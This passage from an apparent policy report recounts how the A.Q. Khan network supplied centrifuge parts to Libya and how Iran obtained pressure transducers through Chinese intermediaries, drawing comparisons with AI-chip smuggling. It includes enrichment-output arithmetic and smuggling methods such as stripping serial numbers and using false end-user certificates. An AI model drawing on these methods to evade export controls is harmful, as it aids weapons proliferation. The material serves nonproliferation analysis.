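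The price is uncertain. *AQ Khan Redux*, a 2023 commentary by Daniel Salisbury for RUSI, a London defence institute, repeats a story from George Tenet, then director of the CIA. The agency believed Khan had charged $100 million, but when American officials mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million.

### What the plant could have produced

Albright and Hinderstein put the capacity of 10,000 P2s at roughly 50,000 SWU of enrichment work a year and allow 200 SWU for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. At 25 kilograms per weapon, the calculation is:

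10,000 machines × 5 SWU = 50,000 SWU a year

50,000 SWU ÷ 200 SWU per kilogram = 250 kilograms a year

250 kilograms ÷ 25 kilograms per weapon = 10 weapons a year

Using 193 SWU per kilogram instead raises the output slightly, to about 259 kilograms. Libya's original order of 5,000 machines would have produced half as much.

These figures assume that the plant had enough uranium to process. With waste at 0.3 per cent uranium-235, each kilogram enriched to 90 per cent requires about 219 kilograms of natural uranium, so the plant would have used about 55 tonnes a year. Libya had 1,587 tonnes in the form of yellowcake (concentrated uranium ore), enough for nearly thirty years. But centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride, and Libya had no facility that could make it. Libya had ordered one, according to the IAEA's May 2004 report in the same series, but the supplier never delivered that part of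 the equipment.

The network sold Libya about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in 2000 and 2001. That was enough to make only about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a quarter of what one weapon needs. Even the 20 tonnes first discussed would have supplied only two or three weapons. So even with all 10,000 centrifuges running, Libya might still have had to wait for a conversion plant to make more hexafluoride.

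### Workshops, brokers and Dubai

Pakistan had supplied the early machines from its own stock, but the network decided to have the 10,000 P2s made elsewhere. According to the IAEA, components and equipment came from 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Spain and Pakistan itself. Intermediaries held the designs and gave each workshop part of the job.

Tahir at first planned to make centrifuge components in Turkey. In 2001 he instead offered a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company whose factory in Shah Alam had about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE belonged to Scomi Group, in which the son of Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi had a stake. SCOPE made 14 kinds of aluminium component under a single contract worth about 13 million ringgit (then $3.4 million). The contract covered at most 15 per cent of the components Libya needed, according to a report by the Institute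 for Science and International Security, Albright's research organisation, as summarised by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

A Swiss family of engineers, the Tinners, supplied the expertise. Urs Tinner joined the factory as a consultant in April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, and set up the machine tools. He bought them through his father, Friedrich, and in some cases through a company owned by his brother, Marco. According to the police, Friedrich had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Whenever the workers finished a component, Urs took back his drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computers, telling the staff that he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

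SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The Malaysian police named two grades and said neither was subject to export controls. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a June 2002 invoice to Urs Tinner that also lists tubes of a stronger alloy for P1 rotors. Such tubes are on the nuclear dual-use lists and normally need an export licence. Another Malaysian company, close to SCOPE, made them into rotors. The papers also show that the parties did business openly. SCOPE sent Bikar drawings of defective tubes, and Bikar asked its own broker for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes were poor quality.

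Some parts passed through several countries before they reached Dubai. SCOPE's predecessor company bought aluminium for motor housings in Singapore and had it sent to a Swiss firm for machining. The finished housings went to Turkey, where a workshop inserted the motors. Turkish workshops also assembled frequency converters from imported subcomponents and shipped them to Dubai with false end-user certificates. The network repackaged the goods in Dubai for Libya.

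SCOPE sent four shipments to Aryash Trading, a company in Dubai, between December 2002 and August 2003. An earlier packing list named a different Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but the goods went to a third company on Urs Tinner's instructions. Police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya. Dubai suited the network because shipments through its free trade zone faced few meaningful controls. Albright and Hinderstein report that most of the items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of them more than once.

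The pipework came from South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces the deal to a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, where Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German-born engineer with a consulting firm near Johannesburg, whether his company could make some piping. It could not, but Tahir offered him $1 million to find a company that could. Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who owned an engineering company called Tradefin and, like Wisser, had worked in South Africa's nuclear programme. Over three years Tradefin built a two-storey steel system of pipes, pumps and valves, weighing about 200 tons, to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and draw off the product.

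By May 2003, Tradefin had assembled and tested the system. Two visitors, who said they were Egyptian, spent a week inspecting it. Workers then took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers in the order the customer would need to unpack them.

The *Los Angeles Times* says the system was built for 1,000 centrifuges and could have supplied several bombs a year. A thousand P2s would have produced enough uranium for only about one a year. Libya told the IAEA that its engineers had studied a complete set of supporting equipment for 10,000 centrifuges in "another African country", presumably South Africa. The larger figure fits the order and the claim about several bombs much better.

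A centrifuge plant suits this kind of piecework because an ordinary machine shop can make a casing or a flange. Chip smugglers have no equivalent of SCOPE, so they have to divert finished chips.

### Who knew what the parts were for

How much a supplier knew depended largely on the component. SCOPE's staff believed that they were making parts for the oil and gas industry, and the police concluded that its managers did not know the real purpose either. That conclusion is plausible, since Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not tell from photographs that the seized parts belonged to a centrifuge, though it also suited the government, because the prime minister's son had money in SCOPE's parent company. Urs Tinner, however, must have known what he was working on, since he has said that he deliberately falsified some centrifuge components.

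A hexafluoride processing system is much harder to mistake for something else. Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew it was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said Meyer did not know the plant was in Libya. Wisser told police that Tahir had described the piping as equipment for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates, and added, "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that." Wisser and his employee Daniel Geiges, who had helped refine the drawings, also said they thought the system was for purifying water. A South African magistrate did not find their explanations credible, given Wisser's experience in the nuclear industry.

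Some of the accusations rest mainly on Tahir's word. He told police that Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had set up Gulf Technical Industries, prepared the plans for Workshop 1001 and supplied a lathe for it. Griffin denies involvement in any weapons programme. Dawn reported that he had never been prosecuted and that, according to Griffin, British authorities had dropped their case against him.

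### The seizure from the BBC China

American and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s they had signs that he was helping Iran and North Korea. When American officials raised the matter, Pakistan usually denied it, and the United States would not or could not produce enough evidence to change Pakistan's position. By mid-2000 British intelligence had also noticed more activity in Libya's programme.

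Salisbury writes that Western intelligence had moles inside the network by the time of the seizure, but it is less clear when they got there. Some reports say Urs Tinner was working for the CIA as early as 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the agency to 2003 and think he may have been a reluctant source before then. The Institute for Science and International Security doubts the earlier date because he was still taking care over the quality of the aluminium in March 2002.

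The agencies mostly watched the network for several years, until the American and British governments decided in early 2003 to shut it down. That summer they followed a shipment out of Malaysia. According to a press account summarised in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, dockers loaded five containers of centrifuge parts in August, satellites tracked them to Dubai, and someone there relabelled them as used machinery before they were loaded onto the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship.

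On 4 October 2003, the authorities diverted the ship to Taranto in southern Italy after it had passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya. American and Italian officials reportedly gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. US military trucks took all five containers to a guarded warehouse, and the governments kept the operation secret for weeks.

The Malaysian police listed nine kinds of aluminium part from the containers, 25,442 parts in total. They included 2,208 outer casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings, packed in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. If each centrifuge takes one of each, the shipment would have equipped about a fifth of the planned plant.

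The agencies knew exactly which five containers to take from the BBC China but did not know about everything on board. The IAEA confirmed that another container from the ship, holding P2 components, reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had given up its programme, and that Libya reported its arrival. Albright and Hinderstein say that the ship was also carrying many centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which the United States and its allies did not intercept. Tahir told police that a Turkish consignment on the ship got through, and that he arranged another shipment of Turkish electrical equipment two weeks after the seizure.

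### Libya's renunciation and Khan's confession

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure's influence on this decision is disputed. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that it had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role". But according to *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004), a report in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, Libya had already been holding secret talks about its weapons for six months before the seizure. In his review of British intelligence, published in edited form in The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), Lord Butler judged that the invasion of Iraq had probably accelerated a change already under way.

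The seizure's clearest effect was to limit what Libya could hide. Colonel Gaddafi may have hoped to improve relations with the West while keeping some of his programmes. The centrifuge parts gave British and American negotiators proof of the purchases that they could show his officials without revealing their informants.

It also changed the American position with Pakistan. Early in 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told President Pervez Musharraf that the United States would soon publish its information about Khan. Pakistan detained Khan, and on 4 February he confessed on television to selling nuclear technology. Musharraf pardoned him conditionally and kept him under house arrest. Khan said he had acted without the government's knowledge. Many specialists doubted this, but Pakistan let foreign investigators question him only in writing.

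Other investigators had to start with the evidence from Libya and trace the network from there. Between January and March 2004, Libya gave up its centrifuge equipment, which went to the United States, and handed the IAEA two compact disks containing drawings and assembly instructions for the P1 and P2. Inspectors compared the drawings with early European designs, sampled uranium particles from the parts, and interviewed members of the network. Particles of enriched uranium on some of the machines supported Libya's claim that the machines were already contaminated when they arrived from abroad.

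The South African pipework remained hidden for almost a year. Tahir had told Malaysian police that an attempt to buy pipes in South Africa had failed. But American investigators in Libya found a lathe that had passed through Tradefin in 2001, and in December 2003 they asked the South African government to look into the company. The first police inquiries found evidence only of the lathe, but they alarmed Wisser, who later said he had urged Meyer to melt the system down and burn the drawings. The Mail & Guardian (2006) quotes an alleged text message from this period: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all."

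Meyer did not want to destroy the system. His lawyer said that Meyer considered it a work of art and that it belonged to a client. On 30 August 2004 the IAEA reported that it was still looking for a consignment of hexafluoride equipment that had never reached Libya. Two days later South African police raided Tradefin and found all 11 containers, along with five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs.

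### The missing rotors

When Libya ended the programme, it had received no rotating parts, such as maraging steel rotor tubes or bellows, for its 10,000 P2 centrifuges. Without them, the thousands of casings and other fixed parts could not enrich uranium.

The network had tried to have rotors made in South Africa. Late in 2000 Gulf Technical Industries sent Tradefin a specialised lathe for the work, but Meyer's lawyer said that the company dropped it because it could not get the right steel there. A year later Tradefin sent the lathe back to Dubai, and it ended up in Libya. The Institute for Science and International Security could not identify any workshop with a contract for the steel rotors and bellows, and thought that Workshop 1001 might have had to make whatever the network could not buy.

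Albright and Hinderstein thought that, without the exposure, Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade. Salisbury is more doubtful, citing the argument that Libya could not absorb the technology and that much of it hardly left its packing crates. The inspectors' findings support the sceptics. Libya had money and a willing seller, but these did not make up for its weak domestic industry. It had spent years on small cascades of the simpler P1 centrifuge without completing one, and it lacked the rotors, pipework and supply of uranium hexafluoride for the much larger P2 plant.

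A buyer of AI servers doesn't depend on a full set in this way, because half of an order still works without the rest.

### The case for and against waiting

In 2000 a British customs investigator, Atif Amin, found evidence that Khan's network was supplying Libya. *Dawn* reported that MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, had him taken off the case. If the governments had acted then, Libya would have had only 20 working or repairable P1 centrifuges and a store of components. Over the next three years it acquired the hexafluoride, the machine shop, the weapon documents and a large quantity of P2 parts.

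The case for waiting is that early arrests would have caught a few middlemen and warned the rest of the network. Pakistan had dismissed earlier accusations, and it detained Khan only when the physical evidence of 2003 and Libya's cooperation put it under enough pressure. Butler's review called the network's exposure "a remarkable tribute to the work of the intelligence agencies".

The gamble largely succeeded with the hardware. Libya never had a working cascade, and it no longer has the equipment it received. But no one can be sure of having recovered every copy of the designs. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form and was therefore easy to copy. Some members of the network had more recent weapon documents than those found in Iran. Albright and Hinderstein feared that the surviving files could become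 the basis of a new network.

Even after years of watching, the agencies still had gaps in their knowledge, as the Turkish cargo and the South African containers show. Waiting would do harm sooner with AI chips, because an investigator who lets a diverted shipment through in order to follow it also lets the buyer use the servers as soon as they have power.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

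President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Kraków on 31 May 2003, four months before the seizure. Its members agree to cooperate on interdicting cargo related to weapons of mass destruction, which means stopping a shipment before it reaches its end user. The PSI is a set of joint activities rather than an organisation, and it had no budget.

The Bush administration presented the interception of the BBC China as the first great success of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the centrifuge parts, and a State Department spokesman made a similar claim in Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Albright and Hinderstein also credit the PSI.

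John Wolf, then the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, disagreed. The Arms Control Association's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* quotes him as saying the operation was "separate" from the initiative. Foreign officials familiar with the seizure said the same, according to the association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. Wolf's account deserves more weight than Rice's because he was responsible for the policy and contradicted a claim that made his own administration look good.

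The operation did need the kind of cooperation that the PSI was meant to encourage, since the German authorities contacted the shipowner and Italy provided the port. But the four governments could have arranged this without the PSI, and it would not have helped unless they knew which ship to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* says that many observers believe the PSI's commitments have improved cooperation, but also notes early criticism that its effectiveness would be hard to measure.

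### Light punishments and Resolution 1540

The seizure led to investigations in many countries but few heavy sentences. This was partly for political reasons, since Khan was a national hero in Pakistan and the government there feared disrupting its own weapons programme. Pakistan detained many other people after the scandal broke but had prosecuted none of them by 2006.

Elsewhere, prosecutors needed testimony from participants. Meyer was arrested the day after the raid on his factory, but he soon agreed to testify against Wisser and Geiges, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him. Courts in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland later convicted several of the engineers, mostly under plea agreements.

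In Malaysia the obstacle was the law. The police argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty controls nuclear material but not centrifuge components, and that Malaysia's atomic energy act did not cover the parts SCOPE made. The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access, does cover specialised equipment, but Malaysia had not signed it. The police added that most of the network's members were Europeans whose governments had accepted stricter rules. The police chief said in Fox News' *Confessed Nuclear Black Marketeer Freed* (February 2004) that Tahir had committed no crime in Malaysia and was free to leave. Malaysia later detained him but had not tried him by March 2006.

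The UN Security Council dealt with this gap in April 2004 by adopting Resolution 1540. It requires every member state to make it a crime to help non-state actors, such as private dealers and terrorist groups, obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to maintain effective export controls on related goods. The United States had proposed the measure in September 2003, before the seizure. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the resolution bound all 191 UN members, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2004, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that all its members should adopt catch-all rules.

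A legal duty to control exports has little effect unless governments enforce it. South Africa and Turkey already belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group when workshops there were supplying Khan, and membership made it easier for those workshops to import sensitive goods from other members. Albright and Hinderstein expected that many governments would need extensive help to write and apply export control laws. Resolution 1540 also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, so it doesn't oblige countries to control AI chips that pass through them.

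## Iran's purchases of centrifuge parts

Iran was Khan's first major customer. Unlike Libya, which ordered a finished plant and never got a cascade running, Iran took drawings and sample parts from Khan's associates, spent more than ten years learning to make the machines in its own workshops, and bought abroad what those workshops could not produce. These later purchases are the closer parallel to the chip trade, because most of the goods came from ordinary manufacturers that would not knowingly have supplied a centrifuge program.

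### What Khan's associates supplied

Iranian officials told inspectors that they had turned to the black market because nobody would sell them enrichment technology openly. Nuclear contracts with Western companies, worth about $10 billion, went unfulfilled after the 1979 revolution. In the mid-1980s Iran also failed to get research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) describes a letter of 28 February 1987 in which the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed it on 5 March.

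Iran later showed inspectors a handwritten page recording the intermediaries' offer of that year. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the page listed a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines and equipment for casting uranium metal. Iran said it had received only drawings and parts of one or two centrifuges, and had bought several of the other items directly from other suppliers. Iran also had a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in weapon cores. It said the network had supplied the document without being asked.

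For the next six years Iran had only three researchers on the project. The network made a second offer in 1993, and centrifuge parts arrived between 1994 and 1996. Libya had originally ordered most of these parts, and many were of poor quality. Iranian officials met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999. According to Iran, they did so to complain and to ask technical questions. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a set of P2 drawings as compensation.

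Iran first tested P1 centrifuges successfully at the end of the 1990s. By November 2007 it had installed 2,952 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, in 18 cascades of 164 machines each. They were processing less uranium than the IAEA expected of such a plant.

### Iran's own buyers

Iran was also buying from the West through other channels before the network's second delivery. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Physics Research Center Telexes* describes messages from an Iranian research centre that bought equipment through trading companies and used Sharif University as a front. A university is a convenient cover because its laboratories have ordinary reasons to order vacuum pumps and measuring instruments. The centre's former head had earlier worked for an Iranian missile organisation and kept using some of the same companies.

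Purchases increased after Iran decided to build a full-scale plant. It bought vacuum equipment, maraging steel and high-strength aluminium abroad, while Iranian workshops, mostly owned by military industrial organisations, made the centrifuge components. A private contractor who began work on a modified P2 centrifuge in 2002 told inspectors that he had found everything he needed in Iran except bearings, oils and magnets. He bought 150 magnets abroad and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled.

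Carbon fibre was a more lasting problem. Iran's advanced centrifuges need a high-strength grade for their rotors. According to *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020), Iranian industry had not learned to make it. Iran also could not stockpile much of it, because the raw fibre keeps for only one to five years.

American prosecutors accused five men of buying many tons of carbon fibre for Iran between 2007 and 2013 through a broker in New York State. According to the indictments, a middleman in Europe labelled the fibre as acrylic or polyester and shipped it through Dubai, Georgia or Turkey. British officials seized one consignment in 2009, but three others appear to have reached Iran. One of the five, Hamid Reza Hashemi, pleaded guilty. The indictments do not establish that the fibre was for centrifuges, and Iran also uses it in missiles.

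### Why a cascade needs pressure gauges

Pressure transducers are gauges that convert pressure into an electrical signal. The type Iran wanted measures how far gas bends a thin metal diaphragm. It must be accurate at very low pressures and withstand uranium hexafluoride, which corrodes many materials. MKS Instruments of Massachusetts and Inficon of Switzerland made most of the world's supply, according to the Taipei Times (2010).

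A cascade needs such gauges to detect leaks in its vacuum. Leaking air heats the rotors and brings in moisture, which reacts with the hexafluoride to form hydrofluoric acid. A fault in one stage soon disturbs the others, so operators use the gauges to find the faulty stage and correct the flow, or to empty the cascade before machines break.

Albright and colleagues estimated how many Iran needed from photographs of a test cascade at Natanz and from Pakistani drawings that had come to light when Switzerland prosecuted members of the Khan network. They assumed one gauge for each of 15 stages and five more elsewhere in the cascade:

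15 + 5 = 20 gauges per cascade

58 cascades × 20 gauges = 1,160 gauges in early 2012

89 cascades × 20 gauges = 1,780 gauges in early 2013

That is roughly one gauge for every eight centrifuges. The true number is not public, and the estimate leaves out spares and breakages. Gauges break often, so even a plant that isn't growing needs regular replacements.

### The order from Tehran

In February 2009 Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that supplied vacuum equipment to the enrichment programme, wanted 790 pressure transducers but could no longer buy them in England because of a new restriction. Eyvaz turned to Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, who ran a small trading company, and Jamili turned to Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai who had supplied him since 2005. The end user was Kalaye Electric, the company building Iran's centrifuge plants. The UN Security Council had sanctioned Kalaye in 2006.

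Cheng's e-mails, which American prosecutors later used as evidence, describe his first attempts to buy the gauges. He told MKS's Shanghai office that he had a customer in Singapore. Staff asked who the customer was and refused to negotiate when he would not say. He then found the company's local agent, Wang Ping, through an acquaintance. Wang was worried that MKS could trace each gauge by its serial number, so Cheng offered to remove the numbers, and he wrote to Jamili that they had been lucky to meet "a person who loves money too much".

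Wang Ping was already part of a larger fraud. From 2007, several employees of MKS Shanghai, led by the sales manager, Qiang Hu, had been selling gauges to customers that had no licence for them. An American export licence typically let a named Chinese customer receive a fixed number of gauges over two years, so the employees ordered extra ones in the names of real customers and sold them to someone else. They also invented end users, claiming that Racy System Integration, one of Wang Ping's two front companies, needed the gauges to make medical cleaning equipment. Head office in Massachusetts believed this and applied for the licences. Hu's group kept a false set of accounts for its auditors.

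By that time, according to Albright and colleagues, any inquiry to a European manufacturer for more than 50 gauges would have led to an investigation. MKS's head office had less reason to be suspicious, because the orders came from its own subsidiary and it relied on colleagues there to identify the buyers.

### What reached Iran

Once the gauges arrived in Shanghai, Cheng inspected them, removed their serial numbers and sent the gauges to Hong Kong, where a courier company collected them for delivery to Tehran. The Iranian buyers had asked for lots of 50 to 150 so that MKS would not notice. MKS exported the first 185 gauges in four shipments between April and August 2009, and another 1,000 in seven shipments between April 2010 and March 2011. Eyvaz and Jamili paid Cheng more than $1.8 million.

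In *US v. Cheng* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit put the total at "at least 1,185" gauges. In his guilty plea, Cheng admitted to exporting only the 185 gauges from 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran*. The larger figure comes from the evidence at his sentencing. Albright and colleagues estimated that 1,185 gauges would have been enough for 59 cascades, about as many as Iran had installed by early 2012.

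Iran also had sources other than Cheng. On 24 January 2009, a company in China ordered $112,303.72 worth of gauges from the Taiwan agent of Inficon, a Swiss firm, for delivery to Shanghai. After making a first payment, the company sent a revised order, backdated to 24 January, with new shipping instructions. That March the agent shipped 108 gauges to Iran, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Procures Swiss-Made Pressure Transducers Via Chinese, Taiwanese Firms* (2010).

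In April Canadian police arrested a man on evidence that he had tried to send two more pressure transducers through Dubai. *A Smuggler's Procurement of Nuclear Dual-Use Pressure Transducers for Iran* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes the case. Iran was then secretly building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, which Western governments exposed that autumn. An agency that knew of all three orders could have guessed that Iran was equipping more cascades.

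### How investigators exposed the scheme

In 2008, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad toured Natanz, and his office published photographs in which MKS gauges are visible on the centrifuge equipment. Prosecutors cited the photographs in the indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Detained in United Kingdom for Illegally Exporting U.S. Manufactured Parts* (2014). The gauges in them cannot have come from Cheng, who shipped his first in April 2009, so Iran must have had an earlier supplier.

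Another sign was an unusual rise in the number of gauges head office was sending to Shanghai, though a successful sales team would have caused the same rise.

American officers arrested Hu near the company's headquarters in May 2012. Cheng remained free until 7 February 2014, when British police detained him at the United States' request. He had travelled to Britain for a football match. Investigators had already obtained e-mails under search warrants, and they recovered more from the computer he had with him. The evidence included over 60,000 lines of chat with Jamili about orders, prices and payments.

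Cheng had removed the gauges' serial numbers, and in April 2011 the Iranian buyers began to doubt that the unmarked gauges were really American. To reassure them, Cheng sent Jamili photographs of the gauges and the original cartons, one of which bore the name of an MKS Shanghai employee. Prosecutors later used the photographs as exhibits, and they were some of the most useful evidence.

The evidence does not account for all the gauges Hu's group sold. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* reports that Hu admitted supplying unauthorised customers with gauges worth over $6.5 million. When the charges against Cheng became public, Stewart, Stricker and Albright (2014), in *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran*, wrote that the case linked thousands of diverted gauges to Iran's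 centrifuge programme, but the court record supports only 1,185. The other buyers have not been identified and may have included North Korea and Pakistan.

### The sentences

Cheng pleaded guilty on 18 December 2015 to six of the ten counts against him. On 27 January 2016 Judge Patti Saris sentenced him to nine years in prison. The sentencing guidelines range was 46 to 57 months, but Saris exceeded it because of the threat to American security, the size and number of the sales, and the planning behind them. The appeal court upheld the sentence on 1 March 2017. It rejected a comparison with Hu, who had received 34 months, because Hu had not known that any gauges were going to Iran.

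Saris found that Cheng had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods to Iran*. The evidence that the gauges went to the enrichment programme is strong, and Cheng knew that Kalaye Electric was the end user. Whether Iran still had a weapons programme is less certain. When Cheng later tried to have his sentence set aside, his lawyers offered an expert who believed that Iran had ended its weapons programme in 2003. Saris replied that supplying any enrichment programme was an extreme threat, because Iran could return to weapons-grade production at any time.

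Jamili never faced trial. Iran refused to extradite him, and the United States dropped the charges against him in a prisoner exchange on 16 January 2016, the day the nuclear deal took effect. The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016) questioned what message this sent to other middlemen. The buyers in Tehran had little to fear, although Chinese traders had reason to be more careful about where they travelled.

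### How inspectors and UN experts traced purchases

The IAEA could not seize computers, so its inspectors compared Iran's account with records held elsewhere. They examined contracts, shipping papers for the 1994 and 1995 deliveries, and the P2 contractor's logbooks. They also interviewed members of the Khan network and asked other governments about particular sales. The contractor's account of his cancelled magnet orders, for example, matched what inspectors had learned independently.

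At Iranian sites, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran's declared material could not explain. According to Iran Watch, they concluded in 2005 that the particles had probably come in on imported centrifuge parts. But samples from the foreign site where Iran said the network had stored the parts showed no trace of nuclear material. The inspectors usually concluded only that Iran's statements were consistent with other information they had, which left open whether Iran had told them everything.

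The Security Council also had panels of experts, one for Iran from 2010 until the nuclear deal took effect and another for North Korea. They could study seized goods and ask governments for commercial records but could not force anyone to answer. A member state gave the North Korea panel documents showing that a North Korean agent had bought pressure transducers in 2013 and 2016 from a Shanghai manufacturer, ZhengTai. The panel asked China for customs, visa and financial records. China answered that the company had never exported anything, although its website advertised sales to Korea, Russia and the United States. On paper the North Korean purchases were domestic sales between Chinese companies, so no exporter had applied for a licence.

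### The 2015 deal's procurement channel

The nuclear deal gave Iran a lawful way to buy restricted goods, which was meant to make smuggling easier to recognise. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a government whose companies wanted to sell Iran listed nuclear or dual-use goods had to submit the proposed sale to the Council. A working group of the deal's parties reviewed the proposal and recommended whether to approve it. Iran agreed to let the exporting country check where dual-use goods ended up. Earlier resolutions had banned sales of high-strength carbon fibre to Iran, but Albright and colleagues note that the deal allowed Iran to obtain it through this process.

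The channel also made investigators' work easier. If Iran bought a listed item without approval, it broke the rules, whatever it said the item was for. Under the older controls, officials often had to argue about an item's purpose, as the British did over Emerson's inverters.

But the seller had to start the procedure, and could do so only if it knew the goods were going to Iran. MKS's head office thought it was supplying customers in China, so it would have had nothing to submit. In March 2016 The Diplomat warned that the system still had no way to deal with middlemen who bought from specialist manufacturers. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which made even an approved sale risky for any company with American business.

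### Delay, cost and quality

Concealment raised the price Iran paid for gauges. Cheng's cost a little under $1,800 each, while legitimate customers of MKS paid $1,000 to $1,200. The Inficon order works out at about $1,040 a gauge if it covered the 108 that reached Iran. Iran was paying Cheng 50 to 80 per cent above the ordinary price, much more than the 15 to 25 per cent commission that Khan had described. But the extra cost of 1,185 gauges was less than $1 million, hardly enough to make a government reconsider an enrichment programme.

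Poor quality probably did more harm. A buyer on the black market cannot easily return faulty goods, and Iran spent years complaining about Khan's parts. Over 10 per cent of ZhengTai's copies of MKS gauges failed. In a case against two people accused of trying to buy centrifuge materials for Iran, the U.S. Department of Justice recorded a complaint that Chinese aluminium alloy was also poor.

Whether the controls delayed Iran's programme is harder to judge. David Albright, who testified for the prosecution at Cheng's sentencing, and his colleagues call the controls on pressure transducers "a form of a brake" on enrichment programmes. Some of the evidence from Cheng's case suggests otherwise. In June 2011 Jamili told Cheng that the buyers had enough gauges in their warehouse for the next six months and did not want another thousand. Hu's arrest in May 2012 closed the MKS route, yet the number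 of installed cascades rose from 58 to 89 in the year to early 2013. At the estimated 20 gauges per cascade, the 31 additional cascades needed about 620 more gauges. Iran must have had other suppliers or a larger stock, or managed with fewer gauges.

The evidence of delay is stronger for materials that Iran needed in bulk. The cancelled magnet orders left the P2 contractor with 150 magnets for a design that would have needed thousands. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* notes that Iran had gone several years without making IR-2m centrifuges, which have maraging steel bellows, and reports speculation that it was short of the steel. If a shortage was the reason, it did not last, because Iran later installed thousands more IR-2m centrifuges.

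Much of the early delay had other causes. Iran took about twelve years to get from its first purchase to a successful test, but only three people worked on the project for half of that time.

Iran also responded to the controls by trying to make the restricted goods itself. In April 2019 it opened a vacuum technology centre at Fordow, and it announced a domestic production line for pressure gauges in an official film about the centre. Albright and colleagues, who located the building in satellite images, thought Iran would still have to import some components that are harder to make, such as thin foil of Inconel, a corrosion-resistant alloy. Such imports are more difficult to recognise as centrifuge-related because alloy foil has many more uses than a finished gauge.

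Iran depended only partly on foreign suppliers, but it had to buy from them again whenever gauges broke or carbon fibre expired, and each purchase gave investigators another chance to catch the buyer. A smuggler who delivers a thousand AI servers may never need to go back to the same supplier.

### After the strikes of 2025

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Britain, France and Germany later invoked a provision of Resolution 2231, and on 28 September the UN sanctions that the nuclear deal had lifted came back into force. The restored resolutions ban the supply of enrichment equipment to Iran and leave no role for the procurement channel.

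Russia and China do not accept the sanctions as valid. China's position matters more for procurement, because Cheng's gauges and the Inficon order both went through Chinese companies, and a Chinese manufacturer now makes its own gauges.

How much Iran would have to buy to rebuild depends on what it had stockpiled. Inspectors lost access to the monitoring records from its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the strikes, so they could not determine how many rotors, bellows and gauges Iran had made or stored.

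## Front companies in US chip-smuggling prosecutions

Most public knowledge of how smugglers get AI chips into China comes from American prosecutors. The schemes they describe resemble Sihai Cheng's sales of gauges to Iran, in which middlemen hid the real buyer from an ordinary supplier. Four of the five best-documented cases concern small companies and brokers. In the fifth, prosecutors say a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) arranged the sales from inside the company.

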